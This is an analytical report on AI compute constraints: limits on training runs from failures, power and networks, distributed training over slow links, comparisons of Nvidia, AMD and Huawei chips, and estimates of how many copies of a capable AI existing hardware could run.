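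Published figures can also be wrong. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) found that a widely used training program had overstated the amount of arithmetic in some sparse models about threefold. After engineers corrected a separate counting error, the measured utilisation of a run on 1,536 chips was about 18%.

Networks can slow training even on fairly small clusters. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes training on up to 4,096 chips of a supercomputer, where communication between the chips limited progress more than their arithmetic speed did. The engineers eased this limit by combining many small messages into fewer large ones. Si and colleagues reported that Meta's new communication software shortened the training steps of its Llama 4 models by up to 12%.

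### Failures

If a step can't finish unless every chip is working, one broken part can stop the entire run. Llama 3's training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to figures in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Hardware caused 78% of them. Automatic recovery still kept the model training more than 90% of the time.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, did better on 9,600 chips by detecting faults sooner. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that regular inspections found a crashed network card in 30 seconds, while the standard software would have waited about ten minutes before timing out. Some faults are harder to notice. *MCCL* (2026) describes parts that keep working at reduced speed and slow down thousands of training steps. Salpekar and colleagues traced one fault to a server that had corrupted 32 of a model's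 two trillion parameters.

Larger clusters break down more often and take longer to restart. Salpekar and colleagues estimated that a cluster of 100,000 chips fails every 18 minutes. Restarting took up to ten minutes, partly because the chips needed over three minutes to reconnect to each other. That left eight minutes of training out of every 18, or 44%.

Their remedy uses data parallelism. When a chip fails, only its group goes offline, and the other groups continue with a slightly smaller batch. The repaired group then copies the current parameters from the others. This cut the time lost to each failure from ten minutes to three and raised the share of time spent on useful work to 80%. A test on 256 chips found no significant harm to the finished model.

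| Run | Chips | Share of time spent training | Equivalent number of chips that never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | over 90% | about 15,000 |
| ByteDance | 9,600 | 97% | 9,300 |
| Meta, later run | 32,000 | 95–97% | about 31,000 |
| Meta, full restarts | 100,000 | 44% | 44,000 |
| Meta, partial restarts | 100,000 | 80% | 80,000 |

With full restarts, going from 32,000 to 100,000 chips would have increased useful training time by only about 40%.

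The 44% figure depends heavily on the failure rate. Meta's run on 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions a day per thousand servers. At that rate, a 100,000-chip cluster with eight chips per server would stop every 50 minutes, and full restarts would leave about 80% of the time for training. Salpekar and colleagues' figure of 18 minutes implies that servers in the larger cluster failed almost three times as often. At that higher rate, a million chips would have a failure every 1.8 minutes, but even a partial restart takes three minutes. Clusters of that size will need more reliable parts or faster recovery.

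### Which limit comes first?

The power and chips available at a single site limit the largest training runs before latency does. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment. Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

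According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024 and was 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025. At that pace, it would be about 1.5 million by November 2026. A site of that size running for three months at 40% utilisation could do about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. The largest training run in 2026 is projected to use a tenth of that, probably because the biggest sites are new and developers also need chips for experiments and serving customers.

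It is also only a quarter of the 2 × 10^28 FLOP at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected efficient scaling to end. Reaching that point in three months would take a site with about 4 gigawatts at today's efficiency. The latency wall is a thousand times higher. A run of that size would need at least 4,000 gigawatts, more than 250 times the combined capacity of the 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks.

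Power probably limits a single training run more than chip production does. Broadcom's TPU shipments in one quarter of 2026 exceeded the estimated capacity of the largest site, so factories make enough chips for a bigger cluster, but no site can yet run that many. Networks and failures already make large runs less efficient and will matter more as sites grow, but so far they have raised the cost of training without stopping it.

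Epoch AI compared power, chip production, data and latency as limits, and judged that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP will probably be feasible by 2030. That is ten times the size at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected efficiency to fall for a three-month run. In their simplified model, training for nine months raises this limit ninefold, to nearly the size Epoch AI considered feasible. At 40% utilisation, such a run would need about 15 gigawatts with today's chips, nearly as much as all 99 data centres combined. More efficient chips would reduce this, but a developer that can't get enough power in one place would have to spread the run over several sites.

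## Can weaker or scattered machines replace the best AI chips?

Spreading a training run over several sites reduces the power needed at each one, but the sites must then exchange data over slow links. Suppose two sites train a model with 400 billion parameters, and each step takes 20 seconds of calculation. If the sites combine their gradients after every step, at two bytes per parameter, each must send the other 800 gigabytes. Over a link that carries one gigabit per second, this takes an hour and 47 minutes, so the chips would spend 0.3% of their time calculating.

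### Training over slow links

In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed that the sites should communicate much less often. Their method works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for several hundred steps.
3. Each site calculates how far every parameter has moved since the round began.
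4. The sites average these changes.
5. They apply the average to the shared copy, along with some of the movement from earlier rounds, and start again from the result.

In tests with eight groups of chips and models of up to 400 million parameters, merging every 500 steps worked as well as communicating at every step. For the two sites above, the share of time spent calculating would be:

| Link between the sites | Exchange at every step | Merge every 500 steps |
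|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 0.3% | 61% |
| 100 gigabits per second | 24% | 99% |

The copies drift apart between merges, so their average may be worse than a model trained in one place. Each new site also adds data to every round, but the critical batch size limits how much that helps. *Streaming DiLoCo* (2025), from the same group, reduced the traffic further. The sites merge one part of the model at a time, keep training while the data travels, and send each number in four bits. In the example, the four-bit format would cut the data for a full merge from 800 gigabytes to 200.

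In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, the training took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/800 of the largest known run at the time. It used up to 14 expensive machines across three continents, each with eight H100s. At 40% utilisation, those 112 chips would need about 70 years to do the 10^26 FLOP of the largest runs of 2025.

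DiLoCo also requires every site to hold the whole model. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a site would need 6.4 terabytes for the 400-billion-parameter model, or about 270 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each. A site could split the model across its cards, but they would have to exchange results many times in every training step. The method therefore suits a few large data centres much better than a million home computers.

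### What does a cheap chip lack?

A gaming card looks like a bargain by most measures. Nvidia's RTX 4090, launched in 2022 at $1,599, has about a third of an H100's peak arithmetic speed, which comes to roughly $4,800 per H100-equivalent. Nvidia's B300, a current data-centre chip, costs about $40,000 and counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, or $16,000 each. The gaming card also reads about three times as much data per second from its memory for each dollar. It falls behind on the amount of memory and on the links to other cards:

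| Chip | H100-equivalents | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link bandwidth, each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 0.33 | 24 GB | 1.0 TB/s | 0.03 TB/s |
| H100 | 1 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 0.45 TB/s |
| H200 | 1 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 0.45 TB/s |
| B300 | 2.5 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 0.4 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 1.0 TB/s |

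Memory matters because a chip must read the model's parameters again for every token it writes. *Memory-Bound Inference* gives the example of a model with seven billion parameters, which take up 14 gigabytes. An H100 needs 4.2 milliseconds to read them, so it can write at most 238 tokens per second for one user. The arithmetic for each token takes only about 14 microseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

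Serving many users at once makes better use of the chip, because the chip can read the parameters once and write a token for every user. In this example, the arithmetic for about 300 users would take as long as reading the parameters. But each user's text takes up memory, so a chip with little memory to spare can't serve that many.

A comparison of two eight-chip servers shows how much memory can matter. According to Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, the largest Llama 3.1 model needs about 1,053 gigabytes at full precision. Eight H100s hold 640 gigabytes, while eight of AMD's MI300X chips can hold the whole model. In a test in late 2024, the AMD server generated about 1,970 tokens per second and the H100 server 643, even though AMD's software was less mature and its chips were cheaper. It would take 44 RTX 4090s to hold the same model, and they would have to exchange results over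 links with a fifteenth of an H100's bandwidth.

The H200 is a cleaner test because it has the same arithmetic speed (FLOP/s) as the H100 but more and faster memory. It can produce up to 1.9 times as many tokens. GMI Cloud rents out an H100 for $2.00 an hour and an H200 for $2.60, so a token from the H200 costs, at best, about a third less.

Weaker chips can be the better buy for small models. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites guidance from Amazon's cloud business on the L40S, a data-centre card that uses the same chip design as the RTX 4090. The L40S has about 2.5 times the throughput of the small L4 card at 1.7 times the cost. The H100 has 3.5 times the L4's throughput at three times the cost, so the L40S does about a quarter more work per dollar than the H100. This advantage disappears once the model no longer fits on the L40S.

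### The Inference Performance Index

In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, H100-equivalents measure only peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI calls an imperfect proxy for real performance. Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index in November 2026. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) wrote that the index compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s.

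The index uses Nvidia's GB300 as its unit. Nvidia sells these chips in the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 B300 chips joined by fast links. Nexithon Technologies reports an Epoch AI estimate that each chip can do the work of about 25 H100s on agentic work, in which an AI carries out long tasks such as programming. Each chip has only 2.5 times the FLOP/s of an H100. By that measure, 10,000 H100s and 4,000 GB300s would both count as 10,000 H100-equivalents, but the GB300s would do about ten times as much agentic work.

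Fast links account for some of the difference. Each chip in the 72-chip rack has about 1.9 times the inference capacity of a B300 in a group of eight, although both chips are from the same generation. A larger group can spread the experts of a mixture-of-experts model across more chips, so each chip stores and reads fewer experts and has more memory left for users.

The index comes from a model of how chips perform, but measurements also show very large gaps. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) tested chips on a large mixture-of-experts model from DeepSeek. At 75 tokens per second per user, Nvidia's GB200 rack, the predecessor of the GB300, performed up to 55 times as well as H100s. At 60 tokens per second per user, it produced almost three times as many tokens per chip as B200s in groups of eight.

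At 130 tokens per second, the rack had almost no advantage over the groups of eight chips, and its tokens cost more. A system can generate text that fast for only a few users at a time, and that work fits on eight chips. A buyer who needs very quick answers for a few people may therefore gain nothing from the bigger rack.

Even one machine's output depends heavily on how many requests it handles at once. Nexithon Technologies cites tests in which Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system generated 48,929 tokens per second across 1,536 simultaneous requests, or about 32 per request. With five requests, the same type of system generated 804 tokens per second, or about 161 per request. Total output differed by a factor of about 60 with no change in FLOP/s.

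Cheap parts can sometimes replace expensive ones. In a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius, a server with eight B300 chips ran 512 programming sessions at once. Of the time the chips spent processing incoming text, 60% went to text they had already processed, because they had no room to keep the results. Adding shared storage, which is much cheaper than the chips' own memory, raised output 3.7-fold. WEKA has an obvious interest in that result, but a count of FLOP/s probably could not have predicted it.

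### When is an old chip worth running?

If a $40,000 B300 in a rack does the work of 25 H100s, an H100 would have to cost less than $1,600 to compete on price. Electricity use puts the H100 at a further disadvantage. Artificial Analysis measures how many AI agents a system can run per megawatt by replaying real programming work and requiring each agent to respond fast enough. NVIDIA reports that the GB300 rack ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as chips of the H100's generation.

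Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre draws about twice as much power as its chips. A B300 draws 1.4 kilowatts, so one megawatt would supply about 350 of them, which would cost $14 million to buy. Running the same number of agents on H100s could take 20 megawatts. At an illustrative 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost $14 million a year, so even free H100s could soon become the more expensive choice.

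This comparison uses Nvidia's best result, and the gap would be smaller for models that fit easily on old chips. A company with power to spare may keep its H100s running because it can't get enough newer chips. Where power is scarce, though, an old chip draws power that a much better one could use.

### Joining many weaker chips

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has the strongest reason to try to replace good chips with many weaker ones. American export controls prevent its manufacturers from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines. In 2025 it introduced the CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks. Multiplying the chip figures gives the following totals:

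| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| H100-equivalents | about 290 | 180 |
| Total memory | 49 TB | 21 TB |
| Total memory bandwidth | 1,230 TB/s | 576 TB/s |
| Link bandwidth per chip, each way | 0.4 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |

On paper, Huawei's system does about 1.6 times as much arithmetic and has more than twice the memory. Its network also lets all 384 chips send data at full speed at the same time. But a commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* judged it about half as cost-efficient as the systems available to American companies.

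Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, joins 8,192 chips, and the network can no longer carry all their traffic at full speed. Racks of 64 chips form groups of 1,024, and eight of these groups make up the system. Epoch AI explains that the advertised 1 terabyte per second is the rate at which each chip can send data into the network. Data going to distant chips shares links and may arrive much more slowly. Nvidia's racks have a similar weakness, because bandwidth drops ninefold once data leaves the rack.

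The larger system could still suit mixture-of-experts models. Huawei reports that 96% of the messages between experts are two bytes long, so they depend much more on latency than on bandwidth. But programmers must keep most of the heavy traffic between neighbouring chips, and Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well this works.

Huawei's chips also look like better value for some kinds of work than for others. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's Ascend 950DT will cost about $20,000, half as much as Nvidia's B300. The B300 does 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips have equal memory bandwidth per dollar. Arithmetic is usually the limit while a model processes a prompt (prefill), and memory bandwidth is usually the limit while it generates the answer (decoding). On paper, the Ascend could therefore be as good a buy for decoding, though Nvidia's better software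 probably gives its chips an advantage in practice.

Software has been a greater obstacle in training. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but never completed a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and it went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, but concludes that developers who cannot get Western chips can still train on Chinese ones at extra cost.

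Some companies report more success. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* questions whether this is plausible. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, describes a report that the developer Z.ai has built a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it. A site's power capacity doesn't show how many chips are running there or how well they run.

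### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest for AI. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its computing capacity from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on the roofs to work out how much power the buildings could use, and excluded a group of buildings with too little cooling for AI chips. The remaining four buildings could supply up to 286 megawatts to their computers, though one had not yet started operating.

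They then matched the opening dates to Huawei's chip sales, assuming that chips took four months to reach the site. They estimated that Horinger has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre by computing capacity, and even the highest is only about 12%.

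Power explains part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Horinger's power in use at 170 megawatts, while Colossus 2 has 946, or 5.6 times as much. The remaining factor of 2.5 comes from the chips, because Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent and Colossus 2 about 0.8. With as much power as Colossus 2, Horinger would have only about 40% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

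At Horinger's average of 1.5 kilowatts per chip, a CloudMatrix 384 would use about 580 kilowatts. At Colossus 2's efficiency, a GB300 rack would use about 150 kilowatts. By this rough comparison, Huawei's system needs nearly four times as much power for 1.6 times as much arithmetic. China has abundant energy and may be able to supply the extra power, but each site also needs many more chips, cables and buildings. Horinger cost about $6.4 billion, or $57,000 per chip, far more than the $20,000 that a newer Ascend chip might cost by itself.

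Huawei can't make enough chips to compensate for their lower speed. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Because Nvidia's chips are faster, this comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts the difference at roughly 25-fold. To match Nvidia's total computing power with its 2026 mix of chips, Huawei would have to produce about 39 million a year.

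### Memory and the price of buying more

The main limit on Huawei's production is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could remain around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Adding ten times as much smuggled HBM as China could supply in 2028 would raise Huawei's output to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

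Huawei has responded by using cheaper memory where speed matters less. Its Ascend 950PR, designed for prefill, probably uses memory similar to the kind in phones and reads only 1.6 terabytes per second. Half of the chips Huawei will make in 2026 are this type. They are easier to produce but less useful for decoding.

Replacing a few strong chips with many weak ones also takes more memory, the hardest part to get, for the same amount of arithmetic. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's 2026 chips provide 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, and expects the ratio to reach 9 in 2028. In September 2026, Shilov reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei had put off selling its chips abroad.

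The shortage extends beyond China. Even Nvidia, the largest buyer of HBM, is reducing the memory specifications of next year's flagship chip because of rising costs and limited supply. The shortage may also affect ordinary computers, because HBM consists of stacked DRAM, the kind of memory they use. CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, could devote more than 30% of its DRAM capacity to HBM by 2030, up from 9% in 2026, according to Epoch AI, though analysts also expect its total capacity to triple.

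Buying 10,000 ordinary machines will hardly affect the price of memory. But matching Colossus 2's FLOP/s with gaming cards would take about 3.4 million RTX 4090s, which contain 82 million gigabytes of memory. An order that large would probably push prices up, so the fleet would cost more than 3.4 million times the current price of one card.

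## How many copies of a capable AI could existing machines run?

The chips that trained a powerful AI can run a great many copies of it, because training takes far more computation than running one copy.

Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token. Writing a token takes about two, because the model only has to run forwards and doesn't need a gradient. Training on D tokens therefore uses as much computation as writing 3D tokens. If the chips run copies as efficiently as they trained the model, then

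copies = 3D / (T × r)

where T is the training time in seconds and r is the number of tokens each copy writes per second. The size of the model cancels out, because a larger model costs proportionally more both to train and to run.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, trained on 45 trillion tokens. If the training took 100 days, the same chips could run about 520,000 copies, each generating 30 tokens a second. A single copy would have to write for more than 140,000 years to use as much computation as its training did.

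The formula covers only training on existing text. Developers also do post-training, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, expected post-training to grow from 40% of a leading company's training computation in 2024 to 60% in 2026. Post-training increases the computation needed to train a model but not to run it. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Assuming the model needs 5 × 10^11 FLOP per token, the same computation spread over 100 days would run about four million copies at 30 tokens a second.

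Cotra's method gave 300 million copies because she expected training to take far more computation relative to running the model. Her short-horizon training run used as much computation as running the model for 10^16 seconds, compared with about 5 × 10^12 and 3 × 10^13 seconds for the two examples here.

### How many workers is that?

To count copies on any fleet, whether or not it trained the model, divide the computation available by what each copy uses:

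copies = (C × u) / (f × r)

C is the fleet's peak speed in FLOP/s, u is the share of that speed the chips achieve, f is the FLOP needed per token, and r is again the tokens each copy writes per second. In October 2025 Epoch AI used this approach to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run:

1. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, or 44% of its total.
2. At 5–30% utilisation, they did about 10^25 FLOP a day.
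3. OpenAI's model GPT-5 probably took 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token.
4. The chips could therefore process between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

An estimate based on usage was similar. ChatGPT handled about four billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus a quarter more for software that uses the model directly, the total is 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI's final estimate had a median of 19 trillion.

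The harder step was deciding how many tokens make up a day's work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would give OpenAI about 80 million workers. But GPT-5 may need more tokens than a person for the same work. On METR's software tasks, it used between 100,000 and a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. At that rate, a day's work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI would have 2.4 to 24 million workers.

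Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Uncertainty about the hardware contributes little to this range, since Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI's total computing power was only 0.8 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents. The count applies only to tasks that GPT-5 can do, and OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees because most jobs include tasks it can't do.

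Dividing by the brain's computing power gives a much smaller number. OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day is about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, that is enough for only about 100,000 workers, a seventieth of the main estimate. (Epoch AI gives the gap as 500-fold, which does not match its own figures.)

Part of the gap arises because the division assumes that every brain runs around the clock, while the token method counts eight-hour days. Correcting for this raises the 100,000 workers to about 350,000. The remaining twentyfold difference arises because GPT-5 writes text using much less computation than the brain estimate, about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s for each of the 7 million workers during working hours. The brain estimate is also very uncertain, and figures from 10^14 to 10^17 FLOP/s would give between a million workers and about a thousand.

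### What memory and long texts take away

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) shows how far a simple division can overstate what a fleet produces. It uses Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, which has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Writing a token therefore takes about 64 billion FLOP. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can do 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, so it should write 11 million tokens a second. Epoch AI's final estimate was less than 4% of that:

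| What the calculation includes | Tokens written per second by one rack |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic for the written tokens only | 11 million |
| Reading 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 written | 1.25 million |
| Relating each token to earlier ones, and fetching data | about 600,000 |
| Losses found in tests | 400,000 |

Reading causes the biggest loss, because a model does about as much arithmetic for each token it reads as for each one it writes. Epoch AI estimated the other losses by comparing its calculation with 111 test runs of a nearly identical model. The chips reached about 65% of their theoretical arithmetic speed and 30% of their memory bandwidth, with a further delay of five milliseconds per token.

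Longer texts reduce the output much more. A model stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a KV cache, and it must read them all again to write the next token. Each copy needs its own cache, which for Kimi K2.6 takes up about 280 megabytes with a text of 8,500 tokens. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI chips, reports that long sessions use so much of the chips' fast memory that operators have to move part of the cache to slower storage.

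Epoch AI applied its model to all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025. There were about 3.4 million of them, with roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Dividing their output by 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed that Epoch AI thought users would accept, gives the largest number of copies they could run:

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second | Copies at 35 tokens a second |
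|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

The count falls by a factor of 40 across the rows, although the model and the chips stay the same. The middle row is typical of AI agents that write software, though their sessions can grow to several hundred thousand tokens.

Measurements support the middle row's estimate of about 50 copies per chip. NVIDIA gives per-chip results for the Artificial Analysis test of programming agents, in which requests average about 27,000 tokens. A GB300 running DeepSeek V4 Pro at 30 tokens a second per agent served 57.5 agents, while an H200 served only 1.4. The closeness of the GB300 result to the estimate may be partly luck, because the models differ and agents can reuse text they have already processed.

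The 41-fold gap between the GB300 and the H200 is wider than Epoch AI's 25-fold estimate for the GB300 and the H100. But more memory alone doesn't make a chip better value. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, a B300 handled more work than a B200 because it had 50% more memory, but the two delivered about the same performance per dollar of total cost.

### More copies or faster ones?

An owner can also run fewer copies at a higher speed. In April 2025, Dean worked through this choice for the leading AI company of 2027, which he expected to use 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers. He imagined a chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory running a model with 10 trillion parameters. At four bits each, the parameters take up 5 terabytes. After a reserve for other uses, 11 terabytes remain for KV caches, enough for 440 copies that each keep track of 20,000 tokens. A thousand such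 chips could run 440,000 copies. To write one token for every copy, a chip must read all 16 terabytes of parameters and caches from memory, which limits each copy to 45 tokens a second.

The company could instead spread the model over groups of ten chips and run only ten copies on each group. A thousand chips would then run 1,000 copies, each writing 1,350 tokens a second, 30 times as fast as before. The fleet's total output would fall from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million, because only ten copies would share each reading of the parameters.

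Dean expected the company to choose something in between. His table gives 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second in early 2027 and 600,000 at 430 tokens a second by the end of the year. His summary gives a higher figure for the end of 2027, about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed.

His forecast of the world's hardware has held up well so far. He expected 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million. His memory assumption may be too pessimistic. He assumes each copy needs about 25 gigabytes of cache, roughly 40 times what Kimi K2.6 needs for a text of the same length. Kimi has a tenth as many parameters as the model he assumes, but it also compresses its cache heavily. If the AIs of 2027 do the same, the same chips could hold many more copies.

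### Counting agents from the supply of memory

Epoch AI's current estimate starts from the supply of memory. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, describe how it counts the agents that could run on chips shipped from 2025 through 2027:

agents = GB300-equivalent chips × agents per chip

Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, because the supply of this memory limits how many AI chips factories can make. The four largest chip designers used more than 90% of that supply in 2025, according to Epoch AI. An agent here means one continuous session of a model like those behind programming tools such as Claude Code.

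Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates that existing chips could run about 30 to 170 million agents using the most capable models. Claude Fable 5 is at the bottom of the range, with 30 to 60 million. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, which needs much less computing power. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, as much as 4.2 full-time employees. Agents using the most capable models could therefore do the hours of 140 to 720 million full-time employees, and agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro could do the hours of 8 billion. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

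At the measured 57.5 agents per chip, 1.9 billion agents would take about 33 million GB300-equivalents. Each chip would then run only one or two Claude Fable 5 agents. Those 33 million chips have the FLOP/s of about 83 million H100s, so the most capable models would supply roughly two to nine full-time workers per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for OpenAI works out to about 15 per H100-equivalent. The new total is much larger because it covers all the chips the industry is expected to make over three years, rather than part of one company's fleet.

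The estimate assumes that every chip runs agents and none is used for training or research, but OpenAI used less than half of its computing power to run models in 2025. Li and Bye also warn that slow construction of data centres could leave chips waiting. At NVIDIA's test result of 61,400 agents per megawatt, 1.9 billion agents would need about 31 gigawatts. That is roughly twice the combined capacity of the 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks, though these are only part of the world's total.

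Better software could raise the number of copies. Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter over the past three years, or 13-fold a year. If that continues, running an agent as capable as today's best will be much cheaper by the end of 2027. The count measures only hours of work, though agents often work faster than people and the quality of their work varies.

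Li and Bye are unsure whether anyone will want so many agents. If a fifth of the computing power served paying customers at October 2026 prices, the most capable models would bring in between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if it kept growing fivefold a year. Duane McMullen, a reader, objected that the calculation shouldn't assume current prices because prices are falling too fast. Lower prices would narrow the gap, but if demand still fell short, many chips would sit idle, which would be a clear case of hardware overhang.

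### Is any of the hardware spare?

So far, developers have had too little hardware. Epoch AI estimated that demand for AI output was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, based partly on how heavily engineers at Apple and Meta use AI. The GB200 and GB300 chips available in late 2025 could supply between 500 million and 20 billion, depending on the length of the texts. That was more than enough for short requests, but could have been far too little if most of the demand came from agents with very long sessions.

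Demand was growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold. At those rates, demand would overtake supply in less than five months if they started at 4 billion and 6 billion tokens a second, but would take more than four years if they started at 200 million and 20 billion. Evidence since then points to the earlier date. Anthropic had reduced usage limits at busy hours by May 2026, and in November Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) still described demand as outstripping supply.

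New chips have helped, though not enough to keep up with that growth in demand. According to figures in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, each unit of computing power could on average run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. The growth of computing power itself has slowed. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's total grew by an average of 3.3-fold a year from 2022. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

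Even at the slower rate, a delay in the software makes a large difference. If computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, about seven times as much will be available for an AI that arrives two years later. If the capacity to run agents keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, the machines available by then could run about 21 times as many copies of the same AI.

Owners can also switch chips already in use to a better model, so the number of copies could rise quickly even during a chip shortage. How fast this happens depends on who controls the chips and how much they could earn by using them for other work.

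Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating, and the rest had not yet been installed. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Anthropic probably a little over a million, and xAI between 600,000 and 700,000. The main AI labs at Google and Meta together used roughly 15% of the world total. The five developers with the most computing power therefore probably used less than half of the world total. Much of the remainder went to running other companies' models, choosing the posts and adverts people see on social media, or generating images and sound.

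Developers can obtain such chips if they pay enough. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal made a competitor's data centre available to run Anthropic's models without anyone making a new chip. But the rental price of GPUs rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and a developer that suddenly wanted millions more would push it up further.

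Few developers own the machines they depend on. Cloud companies own virtually all the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes that even Google DeepMind can't use many of Google's own chips, because Google rents them to other firms or needs them for its own products. In the first weeks after a breakthrough, existing contracts may matter more than the number of chips in the world.

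The share of the world's chips held by others may also shrink. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's grew about threefold. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the total and these growth rates continued, they would have about 80% within five years. A developer with 10% of the world's chips can in principle increase its fleet tenfold by taking over the rest, but one with 80% can increase its fleet by only a quarter. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

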